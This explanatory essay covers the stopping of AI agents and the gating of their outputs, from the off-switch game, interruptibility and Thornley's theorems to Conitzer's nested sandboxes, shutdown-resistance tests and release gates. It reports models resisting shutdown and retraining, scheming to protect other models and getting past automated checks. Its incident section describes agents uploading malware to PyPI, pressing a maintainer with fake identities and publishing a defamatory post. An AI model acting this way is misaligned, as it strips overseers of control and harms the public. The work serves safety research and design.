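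The weak point is the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits it. As Thorstad says, this would mean that training places no constraint on behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even though stealing it would be consistent with its training. Similarly, an agent that has obeyed many stop orders will probably obey one that arrives in unfamiliar circumstances. Experiments are needed to measure how probable this is, because counting reward functions can't settle it.

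A system can also have a reason to avoid shutdown without acting on it. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. The request also gives the agent information, because people who ask for a shutdown have often noticed something wrong.

The argument from goals therefore doesn't show that capable systems will resist shutdown. Thorstad adds that arguments about human extinction need a much stronger claim, that systems would resist even if continuing to run led to catastrophe, which would ruin many goals. But when an office is choosing an agent, a plausible reason to resist is enough to justify asking how the designers have dealt with it.

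### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a machine a reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, a machine has an action in mind whose value to a person is U. The person knows U and the machine doesn't, but the machine's aim is to get as much value for the person as possible. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
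- It can defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

A person who judges correctly allows the action only if U is positive. Deferring then yields E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the machine considers possible. Without asking, the machine can get at most max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse, because the person decides knowing U and the machine has to decide on an average. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

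| Machine's choice | If U is +10 | If U is −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This beats acting only if e is below 0.4.

The threshold is 0.4 because the action is harmful with probability 0.4. In general, if U is either +10 or −10 and the action is harmful with probability q, with q below one half, acting yields 10(1 − 2q) and deferring yields 10(1 − q − e). Deferring is better only if e is less than q. A machine that is 95% sure of its action will therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time, and a machine that is certain will defer only to someone who never errs. This can be the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of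 a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

This result is less welcome in an office. The reviewer in the earlier example of overrides corrected 40% of wrong decisions and spoiled 3% of right ones. If 5% of decisions are wrong, and a wrong decision is worth −10 and a right one +10, acting without review yields an average of 9 per decision and deferring to this reviewer yields about 8.9. A machine built to the game's specification would therefore bypass the reviewer. As machines get better at predicting what people want, they become less uncertain and so have less reason to defer.

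The machine also relies on its own estimate of e, which may be wrong. If the person in the table errs 5% of the time but the machine puts the figure at 50%, it calculates that deferring yields 1 and acting yields 2, so it acts, even though deferring would have yielded 5.5. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the system's beliefs and reward function being free of critical errors, because people press it when they think the system is malfunctioning. Carey suggests a small, verified module that detects shutdown commands and can override the system's actions. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its designers specified the rest of the system badly.

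Ordinary training data can produce such a wrong estimate. Developers often show people two answers and require them to pick the better one. According to Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, people who can't compare two answers may pick differently from one day to the next. A machine that assumes they have a single consistent ranking will then treat them as error-prone. They prove that a machine with no uncertainty about such a person's preferences never defers. They propose letting people answer "I can't compare these" and having the machine represent its own uncertainty.

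### Interruptions that a system does not learn to avoid

A system that learns by trial and error can acquire a tendency to avoid interruption without reasoning about it. For example, a warehouse robot might get a reward of 6 for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching one from the yard. On half of its trips to the yard, it starts to rain and an operator orders the robot back inside with no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for a yard trip to 5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, where the operator doesn't interrupt it.

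Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, whose warehouse example this adapts, addressed the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They treat an interruption as the operator replacing the agent's chosen action with another. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

Two standard learning methods differ in this respect. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

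- In Q-learning the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the best action available in the new state.
- In Sarsa the target is r + γ Q(s′, a′), which uses the action that the agent actually takes next.

The factor γ discounts later rewards and is close to 1 here. After the robot steps into the yard, its best next action is to fetch the box, so Q-learning values the step at 10 whether or not the operator intervenes. Sarsa counts the forced return as the robot's next action, so its target for the step is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the others. The average of 5 is less than the 6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed.

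The guarantee assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so the operator can't interrupt it every time. It also covers only what the agent learns in the long run, and it doesn't cover an agent that can predict an interruption and plan around it. The idea still matters for language models, since developers mostly train agents on what actually happened in each run. If they score an interrupted run as a failed one, they may teach the agent to avoid interruptions, as Sarsa does. They could leave such runs out of training, but then the agent would learn nothing from them.

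### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His results, described by both Thorstad and Benavoli et al., show why these requirements conflict.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. For example, suppose it values an uninterrupted run at 100 and a run with a shutdown at 40. If it leaves the button alone and the chance of a press is 50%, the expected value is 70. If it lowers the chance to 10%, the expected value is 94.

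An agent that was indifferent between the button being pressed and not being pressed would not try to influence it. But Thornley also shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one or the other. An indifferent notice agent would stop being indifferent as soon as it expected to produce one more letter by running uninterrupted. Over longer periods, the agent may even accept a worse result now to influence the button later.

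Most of Thornley's assumptions are standard in decision theory, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Thorstad objects mainly to the assumption that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, and not about the tampering itself. An agent that respects people's wishes would care about the tampering, at least once someone had asked it to stop. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to tampering. This seems fair as a point for designers, who can't assume an agent will have such respect, but it doesn't show that agents without special training would defy an urgent and clearly explained request.

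Thornley himself proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. Such an agent may have no preference between two options, even after one of them is slightly improved. The notice agent could prefer 3,000 good letters to 2,900 when both runs end at noon, yet have no preference between a run that ends at eleven and one that ends at noon, however many letters each produces. It would then have no reason to give up anything to run for an extra hour.

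Cullen and colleagues, a group that includes Thornley, trained agents in this way in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training rewards neutrality about the length of the game, which they measure as

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent brings about a game of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always chooses the longer game scores 0. Usefulness compares the coins collected with the most that anyone could collect in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

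Thorstad calls the loss in performance from this neutrality a safety tax. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 9, an agent that always extends the game collects 9 coins and a neutral agent averages 5, yet both get the maximum score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The tax may be small in an office, because people can decide how long a run lasts and renew the agent's login themselves. It would be larger for a robot that has to keep itself charged at a remote site.

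Neutrality also offers less protection than it might seem to. A neutral agent has no reason to spend effort or resources on avoiding shutdown, but if delaying shutdown takes neither, it may do so about half the time. The whole proposal also depends on a pattern learned in small games holding in a far more capable agent with real work to do.

### Shutdown instructability

Conditions on a system's behaviour avoid the need to specify its preferences. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define shutdown instructability by three such conditions:

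- The agent shuts down when someone instructs it to.
- It ensures that people give the instruction whenever they should expect harm from letting it continue.
- It behaves cautiously enough that shutting it down does no harm on average.

*Human Control* uses a model in which the agent makes two decisions. The first can influence what the person commands, for example through what the agent reports, and the second is whether to obey. Separating them makes it possible to identify an agent that obeys every command but talks the person out of giving one. The model also allows for a command that shuts the agent down directly, whatever the agent decides.

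If the agent meets all three conditions, people can expect not to be harmed overall. If it is told to shut down, it stops, and its earlier caution ensures that stopping does no harm. If no one gives the command, continuing isn't expected to do harm, since otherwise someone would have given it. Carey and Everitt prove that shutdown instructability also preserves people's autonomy. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, under which an agent can resist for a while or improperly influence the decision, as long as it shuts down later. For example, a notice agent that resisted shutdown until the noon post had left would satisfy this definition.

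The result assumes that somebody will recognise harm in time if the agent supplies the information. An agent could report a doubled income on page 30 of its log and the officer could miss it, as reviewers often do. The agent would then have failed to ensure the command, even though it hid nothing. To meet this condition, an agent would have to know what its overseers notice and understand, so it would need a correct model of the person, as in the off-switch game.

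### A stop command above every task

Benavoli and colleagues propose to rank the stop command above everything else the agent values. A simple version gives the agent a bonus of 1,000 for obeying and 1 for each finished notice, so the bonus outweighs a batch of 800 notices but not one of 5,000. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because infinity plus 800 equals infinity plus 5,000, and the agent would no longer rank finishing 5,000 notices above finishing 800.

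They therefore keep two separate scores, one for whether the agent follows the shutdown instruction and one for the task. The task score counts only between options that tie on the first score, so no number of notices can make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction.

The first score must favour stopping if the person has said "shut down" and continuing otherwise. If it always favoured stopping, the agent would try to bring about its own shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a system might not learn this from examples. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the system will learn whichever answer was more common and apply it everywhere. They would build the ranking into the system and let it learn only the values of tasks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a related design that puts obeying commands, keeping the switch within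 people's reach and telling the truth ahead of usefulness.

The proposal assumes that the value of obeying doesn't depend on the task, that the instruction is clear, and that the surroundings can bring a stopped system into a safe state. It depends heavily on the last assumption. Stopping an aircraft's autopilot is safe with a qualified pilot on board, but without one, giving the stop command priority would make the situation worse.

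Strict priority also becomes awkward when the agent can only affect probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues note that a literal ban on killing might stop a robot from ever driving, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a stop command avoids most of this difficulty. Yet an agent that puts obedience first could spend all day checking its connection to the office, since each check makes it slightly less likely to miss a command. A designer could prevent this by applying the priority only to commands that have arrived, but the agent would then have no strong reason to maintain the connection. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that how to implement such a ranking is unsolved.

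### A system whose main goal is to be switched off

Thornley's results imply that an agent which prefers shutdown will try to cause it. Conitzer wants to exploit this, building on work by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others. The AI's primary goal would be to be shut down, and its secondary goal would be to help people. As long as it couldn't reach the off switch, it would do its work. If it became capable enough to worry its developers, it would switch itself off.

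Conitzer proposes placing the AI in two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and breaking out of it gives access to a simple off switch. The outer one is as strong as possible. The developers have to ensure that any dangerous ability would also let the AI break out of the inner sandbox. They could, for example, set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access could visit the site itself, and one that learned to manipulate people could get somebody to visit it.

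Conitzer makes the argument precise with four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which the following hold:

- The AI can break out of the inner sandbox.
- The developers test an AI at or above this level, but below the dangerous one, before they try anything stronger.
- That AI breaks out at once and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

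If all four assumptions hold, a weaker system switches itself off and ends the series before anyone creates the dangerous one. Conitzer calls them "rather strong". A sudden jump in ability could produce the dangerous system without that warning. Developers who lose a valuable product each time it switches itself off will also be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and continue.

The AI might not press the switch promptly either. If training has taught it to complete every objective it receives, it may finish the secondary task first, possibly with large effects on the world. It might also start other AI systems to make sure it stays off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a system trained towards shutdown may come to treat the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves, and then stay on to keep collecting the reward.

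The plan has one clear advantage over ordinary tripwires, the hidden alarms that detect dangerous behaviour. Unlike a system that wants to keep running, Conitzer's has a reason to set off a tripwire rather than avoid it. The plan could also back up other methods. But a society that had come to depend on such a system might suffer badly when the system finally managed to switch itself off.

### Evidence from tests

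*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, several of which sometimes resisted shutdown. The tests were artificial, in that the models had a list of mathematics problems to solve and the shutdown would come before they had finished.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attribute the result to conflicting instructions. When they explicitly told models that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared, even if the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro also complied in all of more than 1,000 runs in which the shutdown came after the task. This is good evidence against a general drive to survive in these models. The results fit a narrower version of the argument from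 goals, in which an agent with a job to finish treats the shutdown as an obstacle. That version still matters to an office, which will usually want to stop an agent in the middle of a job.

How often models fail to comply with stop requests in tests depends heavily on the situation. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into three sets of recorded programming work, some of it from real developers' sessions. It tested seven models, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, and gave the models a way to check that the request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across the three sets. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, while Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.1% on all three.

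Without the check, Fable 5's rate on one set rose from 0% to 23%. An unverified request to stop could come from an attacker, which makes the increase less alarming. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 26.4%, across 15 models in simulated conversations, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues studied cases where a person had let the agent make decisions about itself, built many scenarios to put pressure on it, and counted resistance to monitoring, retraining or replacement as well as to shutdown. Agents showed self-preservation most often, in 69% of cases, when asked to give up access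 or computing power, which is one more reason to revoke an agent's access from outside.

More realistic conditions seem to reduce resistance to shutdown, but they don't guarantee good behaviour. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind found sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Businesses hardly ever use such wording, and records of real incidents rarely show resistance. Yet Kahn also describes experiments by researchers at two University of California campuses that didn't use this wording, in which Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another AI was present and in 1% when it was alone. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shadow Self* that misaligned actions were common among 21 agents even in realistic and harmless scenarios,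 although they studied conflicts with human values in general, not shutdown.

Low rates may also make the models look safer than they are. According to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), safety training may teach models to deny self-preservation motives, so asking a model about them reveals little. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use. And Biyani and colleagues measured whether agents agreed to stop, not whether they would interfere with a program that ended the run regardless. Their results show that politely asking an agent to stop is unreliable, failing in up to a few per cent of ordinary cases. They provide little evidence of how a much more capable system would respond to a stop it couldn't refuse.

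### Is full control of a superintelligence possible?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no design will solve the problem completely. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) considers how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people will eventually have to face it and may get only one chance. He complains that researchers have never shown that the problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally check this before investing in a solution.

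Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A car with some common sense pulls over at the first safe place, and one that guesses the passenger's reasons drives on to a rest stop. A car that acts without orders takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them. Literal obedience is dangerous, but each step away from it shifts more of the decision from the passenger to the car. He also considers the order "Disobey!", which no machine can carry out because obeying it would mean disobeying it.

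The paradox shows only that no machine can follow every conceivable order. People need just a few orders to work reliably, and "stop" isn't self-contradictory. The car is a better example, but once engineers have specified a safe state, as they do for chemical plants, a machine can follow the order without guessing what the person really wants. Benavoli and colleagues also consider shutdown a more tractable place to start than alignment as a whole.

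Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, offers another reply. He argues that calling controllable superintelligence impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms from the looser use of "impossible" to mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but a proof about an idealised superintelligence applies to a real machine only if the machine fits the axioms, and the designs in this section all work by changing an assumption about the machine's goals or information.

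Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make AI safer, but holds that anything short of complete safety is insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. No engineer can promise complete safety for any machine, so by that standard his conclusion hardly depends on an argument about intelligence. His conclusion also concerns whether to build a superintelligence. For the systems that people do build, a stop that works 99 times in 100 is still much better than one that works half the time.

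## Keeping outputs from being released automatically

Even a prompt shutdown can't recall letters that an agent has already posted, so an office depends less on a timely stop if finished letters have to wait for release. Under the release principle, an AI system's output reaches the public, another system or an official record only through a separate act of release. The notice agent would write its drafts into a folder, where each would stay until an officer released it. A checking program can also release drafts, as long as the agent can't release them itself and no draft leaves without being released.

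Content filtering has the opposite default, letting an output through unless the filter recognises something forbidden, so a new kind of harm gets past it. When the check breaks down, a gate holds outputs back, but a typical filter lets them out unchecked. In September 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warned platforms that they had only weeks left to adopt measures that stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading (Ofcom, 2026). These measures are closer to filtering, since posts still appear unless a check finds something wrong with them.

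Labelling, which California's provenance law relies on, lets people know that a machine made an image but doesn't keep them from seeing it. Removal after publication comes too late for anyone who has already seen the content or been harmed by it. Chinese providers, for example, must stop generating and transmitting illegal content once they find it.

The main argument for a gate is that many releases are hard to undo. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that an AI system should have no independent authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as a binding legal ruling or the release of code that spreads by itself. They also point out that small risks add up. If each of 10,000 outputs a day independently has a one in 10,000 chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm each day is about 63%.

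Shu and Wei prove that people keep control of a system whose outputs aren't released automatically if it also has no direct control over critical resources and can't expand its own powers without approval. The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, because its conditions already exclude the powers that would give the system control. It is still useful as a design rule, since nobody has to prove that every output is correct.

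### Where the release happens

Someone who asks a chatbot a question expects an answer within seconds, so nobody can approve each reply. People can instead approve the chatbot's standing instructions and permitted subjects in advance, and write fixed answers to questions such as "do I have to repay this?" A private reply reaches only one person, who decides whether to pass it on. A wrong answer can still harm that person, which is a reason to keep the list of permitted subjects short.

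An earthquake warning is useless if it arrives after the shaking, so here too people can approve the release in advance. They approve the wording, the alarm threshold and the areas to warn, and a program fills in the time and place when two independent sensors agree. An alert that a language model writes freely on the spot would not fit this arrangement, because nobody would have approved its instructions.

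Code for a shared project usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The change is released to the project's users when a maintainer accepts it, but the proposal is public as soon as it is submitted, and other people or their AI tools may read and run it. An organisation whose agent contributes code therefore needs to hold the code for its own check before submission, however careful the maintainers are.

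Suppose a second AI system at the benefits office reads the notice agent's case summaries and updates the register of debts. An officer who had to approve every summary would repeat much of the agents' work. Kang and colleagues would instead allow only structured, validated messages between components and send uncertain or high-risk cases to a person. The notice agent could pass on a case number, a sum and a reason from a fixed list, and a program would reject anything else. This would block instructions planted in free text, but it wouldn't catch a wrong sum in the right format, so the office would still want a separate release before the sum enters the register.

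According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, has an automated check that can refuse a task one agent passes to another. It has to refuse at the handover, because the second agent treats the first one's instruction as the user's, which makes the task look fully authorised. When the second agent returns its result, the check reviews that agent's actions but only attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

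### From the draft folder to the recall notice

With a draft-only permission, the agent's account can create and edit notices but not send them. This safeguard fails if the agent can release them by another route. In one incident described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Drafts can also be released without any action by the agent, for instance if a nightly program copies the drafts folder to a website.

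Separate credentials for writing and publishing close some of these routes. The agent holds the writing credential, and a publishing program that does not accept commands from the agent holds the publishing credential. When an officer approves a notice, the publishing program can store a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. The program then blocks any version with a different fingerprint. Without this check, the agent could revise a notice after approval, and a version nobody had read would be published. The separation fails if the agent finds the publishing credential in a file, and it does not prevent an officer from releasing a bad notice.

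An approval queue holds each output until a reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects it. The research on overrides found that reviewers often miss errors that look normal. Showing outputs one at a time also hides patterns. A reviewer might approve each of six correct reminders to the same claimant in one week, although together they amount to harassment.

An office can require two people to approve an output's release in serious cases. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists this control for agents as "Dual-Control for High-Risk Categories", alongside a human approval gate for sensitive actions. Hawaii's emergency agency adopted a two-person rule after one employee sent a false missile warning to phones across the state in January 2018. The rule guards against one person's mistake or malice, but it is much weaker when both people rely on the same false reading or each assumes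 the other has checked.

Limits on rate and audience don't depend on anyone's judgment of the content. The office could post 100 notices on Monday and the other 4,900 a week later if no unusual complaints came in. A fault that affects every notice would then reach only 100 households. But these limits give almost no protection against a single very harmful output, such as a letter that reveals a claimant's address to a violent former partner.

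Delayed sending holds an output for a fixed time and releases it unless somebody cancels. Like an override, it works only if people notice the fault in time. In the earlier example, the doubled incomes arrived at nine and the office noticed at eleven. A one-hour delay would have let the office stop only the notices drafted after ten.

Once an output has been released, the only remaining remedy is recall. An office can send a correction to everyone on its mailing list, but not to people who received a copy from somebody else. Hawaii took 38 minutes to send a correction after its false missile alert. The obstacle is often institutional. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. In cases of informational harm where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly a legal or institutional power to stop the system, not a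 technical means. An office that relies on recall should therefore decide in advance who may order it, and keep a list of recipients and a prepared correction.

### What review costs

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 50 are harmful. A reviewer needs two minutes per output and catches 80% of the harmful ones. A program ranks the outputs by risk, and the riskiest tenth contains 45 of the 50 harmful outputs.

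| What people review | Hours a day | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful outputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 333 | 40 | 10 |
| The riskiest tenth | 33 | 36 | 14 |
| The riskiest tenth, by two people independently | 67 | 43 | 7 |

Full review takes 42 people working eight hours a day, and reviewing the riskiest tenth takes four or five. In the extra 300 hours, reviewers catch four more harmful outputs, or one every 75 hours. If an hour of review costs €30, full review is worth the money only if each of those outputs would have done more than €2,250 of harm. A wrongful eviction may well do that much harm, but a misspelt name may not.

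In this example, reviewing the riskiest tenth a second time does better than full review, at a fifth of the cost. The figure of seven is based on the assumption that the second reviewer is as likely to catch cases the first one missed as any others. That is optimistic, because the missed cases are likely to be the difficult ones. But the office would still do as well as with full review if the second reviewer caught only 44% of them.

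Delay depends on staffing. If an office requires full review but has only 30 reviewers, it can process 7,200 outputs a day, and its backlog grows by 2,800 a day. After five days, a new output waits almost two days. The manager can keep up by cutting the time per output from 120 seconds to 86, which has no visible downside but probably lowers the catch rate. Shu and Wei describe this pressure with a cost formula that adds up human review, AI work and delay. Like many office budgets, the formula leaves out the harm that gets through.

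The figures in the second and third rows of the table depend on the ranking. If the riskiest tenth held only 25 of the 50 harmful outputs, one review would let 30 through. Some harmful outputs would probably rank as low-risk, such as a demand that someone who owes nothing pay an ordinary sum. The office can test the ranking by checking a random sample of the other 9,000 outputs, but with only five harmful ones among them, a sample of 200 a day would contain one about every nine days. The office would need months to notice that the ranking had become slightly worse.

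### When approval becomes routine

The 80% catch rate is generous for people who approve requests all day. Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests in an earlier count by Anthropic and 97% in the count it published in August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

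The testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own code to lose, which may have made them careless. If reviewers in the example above caught 13.6% of harmful outputs, full review would still take 333 hours a day and let 43 of the 50 through.

People look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run individual commands. They may have rejected many plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, but they seem to have read them. An office could therefore ask for approval less often and for larger units, such as a whole batch of letters with its totals and a few samples. Ranking outputs by risk and reviewing only the riskiest tenth may also help. One in 22 of those is harmful, compared with one in 200 of all outputs, so reviewers are less likely to get used to finding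 nothing.

Anthropic responded by replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding the human testers' decisions would have raised this only to 89.6%, because people caught just 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, well below their overall rate. A second check adds less protection than it appears to if it misses the same cases as the first.

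The check reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so the agent's arguments for an action can't affect the decision. It also considers where an output is going, because sending code to a team's private store may be routine while sending the same code to a public one is a leak. The blogger and programmer Willison agrees that confirming every action does not make people safer, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic, which sells the product, advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

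Many experienced users now let the agent work for longer without approval but interrupt it more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. This kind of monitoring can work well for a long programming task, but it is a poor substitute for a release gate because an agent can publish a page before anyone has time to interrupt it.

### Grok's public replies

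Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X without anyone approving its replies first. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how, on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement carried by VentureBeat that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation, at about 3:15 in the morning. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process.

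Nobody can read every reply before publication on a service of that size, though a reviewer would easily have caught these, since they had nothing to do with the questions. Reviewing changes to the prompt would have taken far less work, because one change altered all the replies. xAI had a procedure for such reviews, but an employee could bypass it. This would not have been possible if the program that loads the prompt had rejected any version without a second person's approval. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own. NDTV reported that the company also promised a monitoring team on duty around the clock. Such a team sees replies after publication, so it can shorten an episode like this one but not prevent it.

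The second episode did much more harm. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total number of sexualised images at just over three million, including images of men and about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, and counted swimwear and underwear as sexual.

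Other counts suggest a similar scale. A researcher cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing.

To prevent this, X itself would have had to control the release gate. Asking users to confirm would have changed little, because they wanted the images. The people harmed, those in the photographs, had no say until the images were public. At ten seconds an image, human review of about 490,000 images a day would have taken some 170 full-time reviewers. An automated check, with people reviewing only the doubtful cases, would have needed fewer. Conger and colleagues later sorted 525,000 of the images with two AI models,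 one to find women and one to recognise sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. X could have run a similar check before posting.

A rate limit would have helped less. If X had capped Grok at twice its usual number of images, the account would have posted about 620,000 in the nine days. At the same share as before, about 250,000 of them would still have been sexualised images of women.

On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, and a week later it barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. Grok's app and website kept producing sexual images in private. A gate on public posts would have prevented most of the automatic publication on X, but it would not have affected these private images, which users could have posted elsewhere. Preventing the images from being made requires controls on requests and on the model.

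Nobody seems to have examined the link between the image generator and the publish button in advance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

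### Malicious code in public repositories

Two tests of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 ended with malicious code in public places, although in one of them a person was in a position to stop it. In a cybersecurity exercise that was connected to the internet by mistake, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Anthropic reports that 15 real systems installed the package, and that the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The package was online for only about an hour, according to AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*, but its removal came too late for those 15 systems.

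The other case came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given its test agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

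The maintainer's refusal is a clear instance of a release gate preventing harm, and PyPI had no comparable person who could refuse. But these were different attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much a maintainer's review helps. A gate on the testers' side would probably have stopped both. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, which doesn't require permission to post messages or submit code. It is now building finer network controls. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used, so outputs passed between agents through a channel that nobody had set up for that purpose.

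After its three main incidents, Anthropic tested which of its checks would have caught them. The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two, and new monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because, based on that reasoning, it treated the internet as simulated. A release gate should therefore assess what an agent is about to send and where, and give little weight to the agent's explanation.

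### The attack on a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The project requires that a person can show they understand any new code, so Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent then looked up his work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact.

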